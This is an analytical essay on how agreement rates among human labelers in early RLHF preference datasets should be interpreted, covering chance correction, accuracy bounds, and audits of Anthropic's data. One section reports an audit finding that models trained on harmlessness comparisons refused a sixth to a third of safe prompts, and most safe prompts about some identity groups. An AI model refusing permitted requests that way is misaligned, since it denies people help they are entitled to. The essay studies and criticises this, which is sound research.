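The 2019 rates need one more adjustment, because two people choosing at random among four outputs agree only 25% of the time. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines as

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement rate and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. Strictly, $p_e$ depends on how often each judge uses each label. The papers don't report this, so the values below assume that every option is equally likely, which makes $p_e$ 50% for two options and 25% for four.

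| Pairing | 2019 sentiment | 2019 summaries | 2020 summaries | InstructGPT | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler-labeler | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.37 (one model), 0.44 (training data) | 0.45 (training labelers), 0.55 (held-out labelers) | Not reported |
| Labeler-researcher | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.54 (one model), 0.46 (training data) | Not reported | 0.26 |
| Researcher-researcher | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.46 (one model) | Not reported | Not reported |

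The assumption is reasonable because the labels are "first output" and "second output", and when one model wrote both, neither position should have better text on average. A mild bias toward the first output would also matter little. If both judges chose it 60% of the time, chance agreement would be 52%, and the chance-corrected value for 73% agreement would be 0.44 instead of 0.46.

The assumption would be much worse for a task such as flagging unsafe responses, where nearly all the responses might be safe. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), a study of language models as judges, warns that raw agreement can greatly overstate consistency when one answer dominates, and recommends reporting both kinds of rate.

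After correction for chance, the researchers appear to have been about as consistent with each other in the 2019 project as in its 2020 successor. Their raw agreement rates were about 60% and 73%, but the corrected rates are 0.47 and 0.46. The labelers' corrected agreement with the researchers rose from 0.17 on the 2019 summaries to about 0.5 in 2020. Anthropic's 63% becomes 0.26 after correction, almost the same as the 0.25 for the 2019 sentiment task.

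Even after correction, picking the best of four outputs is not equivalent to choosing between two. Suppose two judges both recognize the same two of the four outputs as bad but have no other preferences, and choose at random when they have no preference. They pick the same output as best half the time, for a corrected value of 0.33. If they compared random pairs of these outputs, they would agree on every pair with one good and one bad output and on half of the remaining pairs. That is 83% agreement, or a corrected value of 0.67. The 2019 researchers may therefore have been more consistent than the 2020 researchers, despite their nearly equal corrected values.

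According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, people generally consider a kappa above 0.6 acceptable and one above 0.8 strong. None of the values in the table reaches 0.6, which requires 80% agreement when there are two options. But the researchers who designed these tasks didn't reach it either. This rule of thumb makes more sense for sorting items into clear categories than for choosing between two similar summaries, where even careful judges often differ.

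### What agreement alone implies about accuracy

Chance correction makes agreement rates easier to compare, but they still don't measure accuracy. To see what they imply about accuracy, suppose exactly one of the two outputs in every comparison is correct by some fixed standard. For example, each pair might contain one response with a false statement and one without.

Let $A$ be the share of comparisons on which two labelers agree. When they disagree, one of them is right and the other is wrong, so half of those labels are correct. When they agree, they are either both right or both wrong, and the agreement rate gives no indication of which. Their average accuracy must therefore satisfy

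$$\frac{1-A}{2} \;\le\; \text{average accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{1+A}{2}$$

For InstructGPT's training labelers, $A$ is 72.6%, so their average accuracy on the shared comparisons could be anywhere from 13.7%, if they were wrong every time they agreed, to 86.3%, if they were right every time they agreed.

This range is too wide to be much use as an estimate of accuracy, but it does set a minimum error rate. If every comparison had one correct answer, at least 13.7% of the labels were wrong. Researchers in other fields use similar reasoning. *An Empirical Study into Annotator Agreement, Ground Truth Estimation, and Algorithm Evaluation* (2013) describes how to calculate the least possible error in a set of image annotations when nobody knows the true answer.

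The range of possible average accuracy widens as agreement rises. Two labelers who agree half the time have an average accuracy between 25% and 75%, while two who always agree could have any accuracy from 0% to 100%. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) starts from this asymmetry between agreement and disagreement.

Corrada-Emmanuel uses such limits to build alarms for AI judges. An alarm goes off when the judges' answers differ so much that at least one of them must fall short of a required accuracy, but no alarm can confirm that they all meet it. InstructGPT's 72.6% agreement rate would trigger an alarm set at 90% accuracy, because labelers who agree that rarely can't all be right 90% of the time.

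With four options, two labelers who disagree may both be wrong, so the lower limit on their average accuracy drops to zero. The 2019 labelers agreed on 46% of Reddit summaries, which is compatible with an average accuracy from 0% to 73%.

### What changes if errors are independent

Getting a specific accuracy from an agreement rate takes stronger assumptions. Suppose each labeler is right with probability $p$ on every comparison, and one labeler's mistakes have no connection to another's. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

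$$A = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{1 \pm \sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

For an agreement rate of 72.6%, $p$ is either 84% or 16%. The lower value is implausible for a whole dataset, but less so for comparisons like Anthropic's election example, where labelers choose between a modest answer and an impressive false one.

The labelers don't need to be equally accurate. If one is right 95% of the time and the other 75%, they agree on 72.5% of comparisons, but their agreement rate alone can't show which one is more accurate. With at least three labelers, it is possible to estimate each one's accuracy from how their answers vary together, as *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) does for automatic classifiers. But this method also assumes that labelers make independent errors.

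This calculation can overstate accuracy when labelers tend to make the same errors. Suppose labelers pick the correct output 84% of the time on four-fifths of comparisons, but on the other fifth the wrong output looks better and they pick it 84% of the time. Two labelers would then agree on about 73% of both kinds of comparison, so the formula would still give an accuracy of 84%, even though only about 70% of the labels would be correct.

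The range of 13.7% to 86.3% still holds in this example because it depends only on counting disagreements. When two labelers make the same mistake, the comparison counts as one where they agreed and were both wrong, whether they made it for the same reason or by coincidence.

The formula also fails when comparisons vary in difficulty. If 45% of comparisons are obvious and labelers guess at random on the rest, they agree about 73% of the time and are also right about 73% of the time. Treating the agreement rate as the accuracy rate would give the right answer here, but only by coincidence.

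In both examples, the true accuracy is below 84%. For a large group of labelers, 84% is approximately the highest accuracy that 72.6% agreement allows, and not a neutral best guess. To see why, let $q$ be the share of labelers who choose the correct output in a given comparison. If labelers receive comparisons at random, then

$$A = 1 - 2 \times \text{average of } q(1-q)$$

For a fixed agreement rate, the average of $q$, which is the labelers' accuracy, is highest when $q$ is the same for every comparison. Any variation in $q$, whether from shared mistakes or differences in difficulty, brings the average closer to 50%. Real comparisons surely vary in both ways, so the true accuracy is probably lower than the formula suggests, even if labelers are right more often than not.

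Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, prove a similar limit for any number of options. If one person being right doesn't make another less likely to be right, a group's average accuracy can't exceed the square root of its average agreement rate, where the average includes each person's perfect agreement with themselves. For 40 labelers who agree 72.6% of the time, this gives a maximum of about 86%. With only two options, the calculation above gives a lower maximum of 84%.

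Xu and colleagues developed their limit to find out when a model is more accurate than the people who labeled its test data. No corresponding theorem guarantees that labelers are more accurate than chance.

### Testing independence on the summarization figures

Stiennon and colleagues published agreement rates for all three pairings on summaries from one model. These rates can be used to test whether the judges chose independently, though Stiennon and colleagues didn't use them for that.

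For a given pair of summaries, let $x$ be the share of labelers who would choose the first summary minus the share who would choose the second, and let $y$ be the same difference for researchers. If everyone chooses independently, two labelers agree with probability $(1+x^2)/2$, two researchers with probability $(1+y^2)/2$, and a labeler and a researcher with probability $(1+xy)/2$. Averaging over all comparisons and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard result about averages of products, gives

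$$(2A_{LR}-1)^2 \le (2A_{LL}-1)(2A_{RR}-1)$$

where $L$ stands for labeler and $R$ for researcher. The idea behind the formula is that there is a limit to how well two inconsistent groups can match each other. If labelers often contradict other labelers and researchers often contradict other researchers, much of what each person does is unpredictable, and nobody in the other group can match it except by luck.

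This test uses a weaker assumption than the formula that gave 84%. Some comparisons can be harder than others, and labelers can share mistakes. The test assumes only that, once the comparison is known, one labeler's choice doesn't help predict another's.

On this subset, labelers agreed with each other 68.6% of the time and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The highest possible labeler-researcher rate is then

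$$\frac{1 + \sqrt{0.372 \times 0.46}}{2} \approx 0.71$$

or about 71%. The paper's detailed table gives the actual rate as 77.7%, with a standard error of 2.1 points. The main text rounds this to 77%, which is also too high.

If researchers shared a single standard and departed from it only through random mistakes, their 73% agreement would mean that each follows it 84% of the time. To agree with them 77.7% of the time, labelers would have to follow it about 91% of the time. Two such labelers would then agree with each other on 83% of comparisons, but the reported figure is 69%.

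There are several possible reasons for the mismatch:

- It could be sampling error. The 71% limit is itself an estimate, with a standard error of about 2 points. If the errors in the three rates are unrelated, the excess of 7 points is about 2.4 times its standard error. Chance would produce an excess that large roughly once in a hundred times, even if the true rate were exactly at the limit.
- The three rates may come from different comparisons. The same model wrote all the summaries, but Stiennon and colleagues don't say that the same pairs went to two labelers, two researchers and one of each. Their tie rule could also separate the samples. When a researcher called a tie, the comparison dropped out of both rates involving researchers but could still count toward the labelers' 68.6%.
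- There may have been very few researchers. The inequality treats the researchers as a large group, but labelers could match the particular tastes of two or three people better than those people match each other. With only two researchers, the limit could be as high as 76%, and with five, 73%. The paper's account of data quality doesn't give the number.
- OpenAI trained its labelers toward the researchers' choices. Teaching labelers the researchers' criteria could bring their agreement up to the limit but not above it. To exceed the limit, labelers would have to know something about how the researchers had judged the same comparisons, perhaps from discussing them in the project's chat room.

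The published rates don't favor any one of these explanations, and more than one could be true. Calculating all three rates on a single set of comparisons would show whether differences between the samples are responsible. Until someone does this, it would be unwise to use the 77% and 73% in any formula that assumes independent choices.

The summarization project's training data doesn't show the same problem. Labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time and with researchers 73% of the time. These rates are compatible with independent choices if researchers would have agreed with each other on at least 74% of the same comparisons. That is plausible, since agreement between researchers ranged from about 65% on the hardest kind of comparison to 80% on the easiest.

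A version of the test for four options also works on the 2019 figures:

$$\left(A_{LR}-\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^2 \le \left(A_{LL}-\tfrac{1}{4}\right)\left(A_{RR}-\tfrac{1}{4}\right)$$

Labelers could have agreed with researchers at most 47% of the time on sentiment and 52% on summaries. The actual rates were 44% for sentiment and 38% for summaries. The sentiment rate is close to the limit set by the labelers' own inconsistency, so they were probably applying much the same criteria as the researchers but making more mistakes.

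On summaries, the rate was more than 14 points below the limit, or about 2.6 times the standard error if the paper's margins are standard errors. Random mistakes alone would be unlikely to produce such a gap. The gap is better evidence than a comparison of any two of the rates that labelers and researchers wanted different things from a summary, because it accounts for each group's inconsistency.

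### The case for treating the figures as evidence

Agreement rates leave the labels' accuracy uncertain, but they do rule out the most basic worry about paid labeling, that people were clicking at random. A researcher will match only half of the choices a labeler makes by coin flip. Even if the two agreed on every other comparison, a 77% agreement rate means that coin flips made up at most 46% of the labels, so at least 54% reflected something about the summaries.

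The chance-corrected value is therefore also the minimum share of labels that were not random guesses. For Anthropic's data it is only 26%, but this still shows that paying by the task did not make every label careless.

The figures are most informative if we treat the researchers' own choices as correct, because the rate at which labelers agreed with researchers is then the labelers' accuracy. By that standard, about 73% of the labels in the summarization training data were correct, and OpenAI's trained labelers seem to have applied its definition of a good summary about as reliably as another researcher would have.

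If anything, 73% may understate how well those labels captured what the researchers wanted. Researchers also make mistakes, so a label that disagrees with one researcher may still match what most of them would choose. If the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time on this data too, and all their disagreements were random mistakes in applying one shared standard, about 84% of the labels would meet that standard. This calculation also assumes independent errors, so it shows only how large the understatement could be.

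Preferences that labelers share with the researchers, such as the one for longer summaries, also don't count as errors under this standard.

The summarization agreement rates provide some evidence of factual accuracy. Labelers and researchers could see the whole post, so either could check whether a summary contained something the post didn't. Two careful readers are unlikely to miss the same plain error often. This reasoning applies less to Anthropic's conversations, where checking a claim often meant consulting outside sources. Later relabeling and audits of these datasets provide more direct evidence of mistakes.

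The case is weaker for InstructGPT, because Ouyang and colleagues published no labeler-researcher rate for the finished data.

For Anthropic's data, the missing figure is the researchers' agreement with each other. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), which analyzes how a company can check labelers against an expert, gives the probability that a labeler matches the expert as

$$\frac{1 + c\,\eta}{2}$$

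where $\eta$ is the quality of the labeler's work and $c$ reflects how far the two people's underlying preferences agree. A rate of 63% means that the product $c\,\eta$ is 0.26, but many combinations give that product. Half-careless labelers ($\eta = 0.52$) whose preferences agree moderately with the researchers' ($c = 0.5$) would produce it, and so would perfectly careful labelers ($\eta = 1$) judging responses on which reasonable people mostly differ ($c = 0.26$).

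## How later papers have used the figures

Most later authors have picked one explanation for disagreement between labelers and built on it. They cite the agreement figures as an upper limit on how well a model can predict human choices, as an error rate, as an indicator of data quality, or as evidence that people hold different values.

Later papers probably still use these figures partly because there is little to replace them. According to Lambert, as of 2026 nobody had released an open model with all of its human preference data and an account of how they collected it.

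### A ceiling for reward models and AI judges

Stiennon and colleagues judged a reward model by comparing its agreement with labelers to the agreement between two labelers. Later researchers have applied the same test to language models used as labelers. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google had PaLM 2 choose between outputs in place of paid labelers. On OpenAI's summarization data, its choices matched the labelers' 78% of the time. The researchers cited the summarization paper's human agreement rate of 73% to 77% and concluded that their AI labeler "performs well in absolute terms".

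That comparison favors the AI labeler. The 78% covers only comparisons in which the human labeler was highly confident, marking 1, 2, 8 or 9 on the 9-point scale, while the human rates cover every level of confidence except ties. People probably agree more on high-confidence comparisons too. The 78% is also the best result from eleven versions of the prompt, the worst of which reached 70%.

Lee and colleagues describe the 73% to 77% rates as agreement between annotators, but those rates all involve a researcher. Labelers agreed with each other on 72% of the training data. Since PaLM 2 was predicting labelers' choices, the 72% rate would have been the better benchmark, ideally recalculated for high-confidence comparisons only.

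On Anthropic's data, the AI labeler agreed with the human labelers on up to 69% of helpfulness comparisons and 72% of harmlessness comparisons. Lee and colleagues cited no human agreement rate for either. Anthropic's 63% agreement rate would have been a poor benchmark because it was measured between labelers and researchers.

Their main evidence for AI labels comes from comparing trained models, not from agreement rates. People preferred a summarization model trained on AI labels and one trained on human labels equally often. They also tried a much smaller version of PaLM 2 as the labeler, which matched human labelers only 63% of the time, 15 points less than the large version. People preferred the resulting model to the starting model 68% of the time, compared with 71% when the large version did the labeling, a difference that could be chance. In a separate test of two models, the one trained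 on labels closer to people's choices did significantly better, so agreement probably still matters.

Some researchers go further and treat human agreement as an upper limit on model accuracy. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports, and two experts agreed on 71.4% of pairs. The researchers call this a "practical upper bound" for any model trained on the labels. Their model reached 65.7% accuracy, and they attribute most of its remaining errors to ambiguous comparisons.

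But 71.4% isn't an upper bound. All three experts agreed on 57.8% of pairs, and on the rest the majority was two to one. A model that always gave the majority's choice would match about 86% of the individual votes:

$$0.578 + 0.422 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \approx 0.86$$

That calculation uses votes the experts have already cast, so it gives too high a target for predicting a new expert's choice. As with OpenAI's news summaries, the highest possible accuracy for that prediction depends on why people disagreed. If the experts were unanimous on 43% of pairs and guessed on the rest, it would be 71.4%. If they split 83 to 17 on every pair, it would be 83%, or 92% for predicting the majority of three experts.

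The agreement rate is therefore a true ceiling only if, on each pair, people either all agree or choose at random. Three experts would be unanimous about equally often whether or not this holds, so testing it would take at least four votes per pair. Until someone collects those votes, it will be unclear whether the model's remaining errors come from ambiguous pairs or from its own limitations.

Language models have already agreed with individual people more often than those people agreed with one another. For *TaP* (2025), three doctoral students judged 300 pairs of responses to Chinese prompts and agreed with one another 77% to 80% of the time. One language model agreed with one of the students 90% of the time. The models agreed with each other more often still, in about 90% to 96% of comparisons. They may have been more consistent than the students, but they may also have shared tendencies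 that the students didn't.

The way researchers run the check can also raise a model's agreement with people. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), an automated scorer flagged false claims in conversations between AI agents, and people then judged whether each finding was correct. They approved 85% of the findings, but two reviewers gave the same verdict only 77% of the time. The reviewers saw the scorer's answer before giving their own, which may have nudged them toward approval. The researchers caution that their figures mix the scorer's mistakes with the reviewers'.

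A more modest claim is that a model can stand in for one more person. In *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), a panel of AI judges agreed with each of two people at least as well as those people agreed with each other, with chance-corrected agreement of 0.71 and 0.81 against 0.68, though on only 100 responses. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports similarly that agreement between language models and people closely tracked agreement among people, while crowdworkers agreed with those people less. The researchers did not presume that the human labels were correct, which seems right, since two judges can be interchangeable and both be wrong.

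### An error rate

Researchers who design training methods that tolerate wrong labels often start from agreement figures, such as two labelers agreeing 73% of the time. Such a figure does not by itself show that about a quarter of the labels are wrong. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024), Gao, Alon and Metzler write that 20% to 40% of the comparisons used to train language models are "noisy". They define a noisy label as one that disagrees with the ground truth, such as an expert's preference.

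Their list of noise rates includes the AI labeler from RLAIF. It agreed with human labelers 78% of the time, so they give it a noise rate of 22%, which assumes the human labels are correct. But the same list gives human labels on another task a noise rate of 19% to 37%. If the summarization labels also contain errors, some of the 22% must be cases where the AI labeler was right and the human labeler was wrong.

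*ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) repeats the 20% to 40% range and models the noise as random flips, with every label equally likely to be reversed. It also repeats a warning from Gao and colleagues that 10 more points of noise can lower a model's win rate by 30 points. In the original experiments, drops of 20 to 30 points occurred only when more than 40% of labels were already wrong. Below 30%, another 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points.

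*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites Anthropic's 63% and InstructGPT's 72.6% as evidence of "incorrect and ambiguous preferences". Its introduction describes both as agreement among annotators of "about 0.6 to 0.7", but the 63% measures agreement between labelers and researchers, and 72.6% is above that range. Later, the paper correctly identifies who was compared for each figure.

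The rate at which two labelers disagree doesn't determine how often either one is wrong. Even if every comparison has one right answer, 27% disagreement could mean an average error rate of about 14% if the two never err on the same comparison, about 16% if their errors are independent and equally likely on every comparison, or well above 27% if they often make the same mistakes.

Using the wrong number can distort training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a noise-tolerant version of direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The developer chooses a flip rate $\epsilon$, and the method replaces the usual training loss with

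$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)\,L(\text{label}) - \epsilon\,L(\text{opposite label})}{1-2\epsilon}$$

where $L$ measures how badly the model fits a given label. The second term subtracts the expected effect of the flipped labels. The guide suggests that values of $\epsilon$ from 0.05 to 0.2 cover most real data, much lower than the 20% to 40% that Gao and colleagues report.

Suppose 73% of people prefer response A to response B because tastes differ, and nobody has made a mistake. Ordinary DPO trains the model toward a 73% preference for A. If a developer reads the 27% disagreement as noise and sets $\epsilon$ to 0.27, the target becomes

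$$\frac{0.73 - 0.27}{1 - 2 \times 0.27} = 1$$

or a 100% preference for A. The correction treats everyone who preferred B as mistaken.

The labels alone don't show whether this is appropriate. If 90% of people prefer A and 20% of labels are flipped at random, 74% of the labels will be for A. The result would be the same if 74% of people preferred A and every label were accurate.

Some comparisons have no right answer, so two labelers can choose differently without either making an error. In one example that Wang and colleagues give from Anthropic's data, someone asks for help with an outdoor running routine. One response asks what kind of running the person is interested in, and the other asks what kind of program they are looking for. Ten reward models gave the two responses almost the same score on average.

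Other labels are plainly wrong. *RE-PO* (2025) describes a prompt that asks for a single number from 1 to 14 and nothing else. The response marked as better starts with the right number but then adds a long series of unrequested problems and answers, some of them false. The noise-tolerant method estimated about a 4% chance that this label was correct. An agreement rate counts a disagreement about this comparison the same as one about the running routine.

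Subtracting agreement from 100% is even less informative when labelers can call a tie. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), a group of trained experts and a group from the general public judged the same 209 pairs. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and opposite verdicts on 4.5%. On the rest, about a quarter, one group saw a difference and the other called a tie.

Researchers continue to build methods for noisy labels. *PORT* (2026) lists methods that soften the labels, discard suspicious comparisons or give them less weight. But researchers often test these methods on errors they have added themselves. *PLC-DPO* (2026) flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in two datasets unrelated to the four early papers. Its method beat ordinary DPO in about 70% of comparisons when 30% of the labels were flipped, but in only about half with the original labels.

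None of the other five methods in that test did better than about 51% with the original labels, and ROPO won only 26% on one dataset. If those datasets contained many random flips, methods designed to handle them should have helped. Either the datasets had few errors, or the errors were not random.

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), reward models remained fairly accurate until researchers had randomly flipped 30% to 40% of the labels. The researchers suggest that Anthropic's labels may already have been noisier than others, because reward models trained on them made less confident predictions. That is possible, but a dataset with many close comparisons would also make predictions less confident.

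### A sign of data quality

In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) treat agreement between researchers and labelers as a safeguard. They explain that label quality affects the final policy, and present the training and close supervision of OpenAI's summarization labelers as a way to avoid the problems of the 2019 project. This lesson is reasonable if the researchers' judgment is the standard.

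The survey repeats the mix-up in the 2019 paper's main text, giving 38% and 46% as the rates at which researchers agreed with labelers. It also presents InstructGPT's 72.6% as the agreement rate after a screening test but omits the higher rate of 77.3% for labelers who took no test, so readers could easily credit the screening for the 72.6%.

Kaufmann and colleagues write that people often favor assertive responses over factual ones, because facts are hard to check without outside help. Agreement rates alone can't reveal this tendency.

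Recent papers still report raw agreement, sometimes next to the old figures. TaP reports that agreement among its students approached 80%, above the 60% to 75% "commonly reported in prior work", for which it cites Anthropic, InstructGPT and one other paper. That range mixes two pairings of judges and leaves out InstructGPT's 77.3%, which is higher than the rate for one of the three pairs of students. The students also worked on different prompts and could declare ties, so the comparison is weak evidence of which data is better.

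A large margin over chance can make agreement look stronger than it is. For *SocialArena* (2026), three people each chose one of four labels for every sample. All three agreed on 39% of samples, over six times the 6.25% expected from random guessing, and the researchers call this a high level of consistency. Exactly two agreed on another 53%, so a pair of labelers agreed on about 57% of samples on average. Corrected for chance, that is 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Labelers choosing between two options would get the same score by agreeing 71% of the time, which is close to the early OpenAI figures.

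Chance correction matters most when one answer dominates. *Inter-Agent Influence* reports 77% agreement about false-claim findings but a chance-corrected value of 0.01, because two people who each approved 87% of findings at random would also agree 77% of the time. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* also reports both figures for the experts who compared research reports, with 71.4% raw agreement and a chance-corrected value of 0.43.

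Researchers also use agreement to decide whose labels to keep. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) had six people judge 120 pairs of answers, then excluded one who agreed with the others less than they agreed among themselves (0.49 against 0.56). This is sensible if that person was careless, but the same rule would exclude someone with an unusual and reasonable view, and it makes the remaining people look more consistent. In 63% of the disagreements among those five, one person called a tie and another preferred one of the answers.

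Items with known answers, where they exist, provide a better check than agreement. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models that handle images and text, uses existing correct answers for some categories and the majority vote of three experts for open-ended responses. The share of unanimous judgments about whether a response was correct rose from 61% to 75% after the researchers improved the instructions. The clearer instructions may have made the experts more accurate, or just more uniform. Testing labelers on items with known answers can separate these explanations, because a shared misunderstanding would raise their agreement but lower their scores.

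### Evidence of different values

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites agreement rates from 63% to 77% in the OpenAI and Anthropic papers to support its argument that a single reward model can't represent a diverse society. Standard training treats differences between people as noise, so the majority's preferences prevail and the model may disadvantage underrepresented groups.

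The worry about majorities is sound, and it is a mistake to treat all disagreement as error. But the agreement rates are weak evidence that the labelers had different values. Some of the variation between 63% and 77% may also reflect hiring policy, because the range includes projects that hired people partly for agreeing with researchers and one that did not. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) draws the same contrast between OpenAI and Anthropic.

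People with identical values can disagree often. *Open Problems* gives an example of outputs whose value an evaluator recognizes only 40% of the time. Two labelers who independently overlooked that value at this rate would agree on only 52% of comparisons, even though they cared about the same things. OpenAI's summarization researchers agreed almost unanimously after discussion, which would also be surprising if most of their disagreements had come from deeply held values.

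Evidence that labelers hold different values has to show who disagrees and about what. *Open Problems* also cites a study that found distinct clusters in people's feedback, which supports the argument better than an average agreement rate does. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examines two datasets with several labels for each comparison. In one, MultiPref, about 39% of 10,000 comparisons showed diverging preferences. Researchers can find these comparisons and study the causes only when each comparison has more than one label.

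The experts who compared research reports had chance-corrected agreement of 0.50 on law and regulation but only 0.35 on the arts. Differences in taste may explain some of this gap, though the experts may also have found reports on the arts harder to judge.

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates disagreement caused by mistakes or unclear instructions, which researchers should fix, from disagreement that reflects people's beliefs and experiences, which researchers should record and study. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend a different remedy for each cause. If labelers understand "helpful" differently, the developer should change the instructions. If labelers have different values, the developer might train models that represent several points of view. If a labeler has no preference, the developer should give the label little or no weight.

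Ghafouri and colleagues suggest telling these cases apart by showing people the same item in a later session, rewording it, and comparing how different people respond to several related items. An agreement rate such as 63% or 73%, calculated from one answer per person, is no basis for choosing one remedy over another.

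## What relabeling and audits of the same datasets found

Finding out why labelers disagreed requires re-examining the comparisons they judged. Several groups have done this, mostly with Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. OpenAI's summarization comparisons have received less attention, and InstructGPT's are not public.

Most of these groups had new people or language models judge the same responses again. Very few checked the responses for factual accuracy.

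### Chosen responses that are false

The closest thing to a fact check of Anthropic's labels covers only 50 comparisons. In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) studied whether language models notice when every option in a multiple-choice question is wrong. They suspected that labelers also tend to pick an option without objecting, so they filtered Anthropic's dataset, drew 50 examples at random, and had three people mark whether the chosen responses were accurate. More than 40% of those responses were inaccurate.

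With so few examples, a rate of 40% has a 95% interval from about 27% to 54%. Because of the filtering, the figure also doesn't describe the whole dataset, which includes many requests with no single right answer.

Góral and colleagues checked only the chosen responses, so their result isn't an error rate for the labels, although they treat it as one. A label that favors a false response is factually wrong only if the rejected response was more accurate, and they don't report how often that was so. Their check does show that many chosen responses were false, which matters to anyone who trains a model to imitate those responses.

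The paper's evidence that people accept bad options is also weaker than its conclusion suggests. Fifty volunteers answered 27 ordinary questions and 3 trick questions that had no correct option. They caught an average of 2.02 trick questions, and 14 volunteers caught none. Góral and colleagues conclude that over 80% of the volunteers struggled. But that average means the other 36 volunteers missed only 7 of their 108 trick questions, so at most 21 of the 50 volunteers, or 42%, missed any.

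A labeler who can only choose between two responses cannot report that both are false. Meta let the labelers for its Llama 3 models write their own answer when neither response was good enough.

### Harmless only by comparison

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues read far more of Anthropic's data for their audit, *Beyond the Safety Bundle*. They took a random 10% of the 42,000 responses that counted as the more harmless of a pair, and sorted these 4,200 into three categories:

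- Acceptable (11.8%): the model refused for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request.
- Unhelpful (44.5%): the response was harmless only because the model failed, for example by producing nonsense or misunderstanding the question.
- Harmful (43.7%): the model went along with the request or expressed a harmful opinion about a minority group.

The sample is large enough that chance hardly affects these percentages. A bigger uncertainty is that only one auditor judged each conversation, so we can't tell how often the auditors would have agreed.

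The auditors applied a different standard from the labelers. Anthropic had asked labelers which of two responses was more harmful, while the auditors judged the response labeled less harmful on its own. If both responses give advice on shoplifting and one is vaguer, a labeler is right to favor the vaguer one, even though it is still harmful. The audit's 44% figure therefore doesn't show that any of the labels were wrong.

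The audit does show that the chosen responses make poor examples. A reward model learns only that one response is better than another, but developers who use DPO often begin by training the model to imitate the chosen responses, as the auditors did in their own experiments. If a chosen response is harmful, the model is then trained to imitate harmful behavior, even when the label correctly marks that response as the better of the two.

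The auditors also used a clustering algorithm to sort the labelers' prompts into ten topics. Nine covered subjects such as theft, drugs and racist language. The tenth held prompts unlikely to lead to harmful answers, such as a question about whether time flows only forward. A labeler comparing two harmless answers to that question has no real basis for calling one more harmful, so such labels are probably close to random.

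### Refusals learned from the data

To test how the data affects model behavior, the auditors trained three small, older models without extensive safety training. They trained each one on the helpfulness comparisons alone, on the full dataset, and on a filtered version that excluded prompts containing any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". They then measured how often each model refused safe and unsafe prompts from XSTest, a test of excessive caution.

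| Base model | Training data | Refused safe prompts | Refused unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| | Full | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| | Filtered | 23.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| | Full | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| | Filtered | 17.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| | Full | 26.0% | 62.5% |
| | Filtered | 21.4% | 59.3% |

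Models trained on the harmlessness comparisons learned to refuse unsafe requests, but they also refused between a sixth and a third of safe ones. Filtering mostly made them refuse fewer requests of both kinds. For GPT-2, the gap between the refusal rates for unsafe and safe requests went from 27.5 points to 26.0, so the filtered model was no better at telling them apart.

The side effects were worst for prompts about particular groups of people. In a second test, the auditors inserted each identity term into the same set of prompts about discrimination. GPT-2 trained on the full data refused 92% of the safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 20% of those that mentioned older people. Filtering lowered the refusal rate for almost every group. The auditors link the differences to how often the terms appear in each part of the data. Terms such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often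 in the harmlessness data, while "old" and "young" appear more often in the helpfulness data.

All of this can happen even when the labels are correct. A labeler who prefers a confused reply to a toxic one has chosen sensibly, but a model trained on many such choices will produce confused replies. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of outputs from GPT-2 trained on the full data, and in 0.1% of outputs when it was trained only on the helpfulness data. Some of these outputs apologized for not understanding the question. The auditors detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so the table probably includes some confused replies among the refusals.

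### Second opinions on which response is better

In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024) had three members of their lab relabel 160 of Anthropic's comparisons, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. Like Anthropic's labelers, the three decided for themselves what these words meant, but they could also answer that both responses were good or both were bad. By majority vote, they preferred the response Anthropic's labelers had rejected in 25% of comparisons and called both responses bad in another 25%.

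The 25% of comparisons in which most relabelers preferred the originally rejected response is not a reliable count of mistakes. The three relabelers had chance-corrected agreement of only 0.46, so three different people might have reversed some of the verdicts. The majority favored the originally chosen response in at most 50% of comparisons and the rejected one in 25%, so when it picked a winner, it matched the original label at most two-thirds of the time. That is close to the 63% rate at which Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the labelers.

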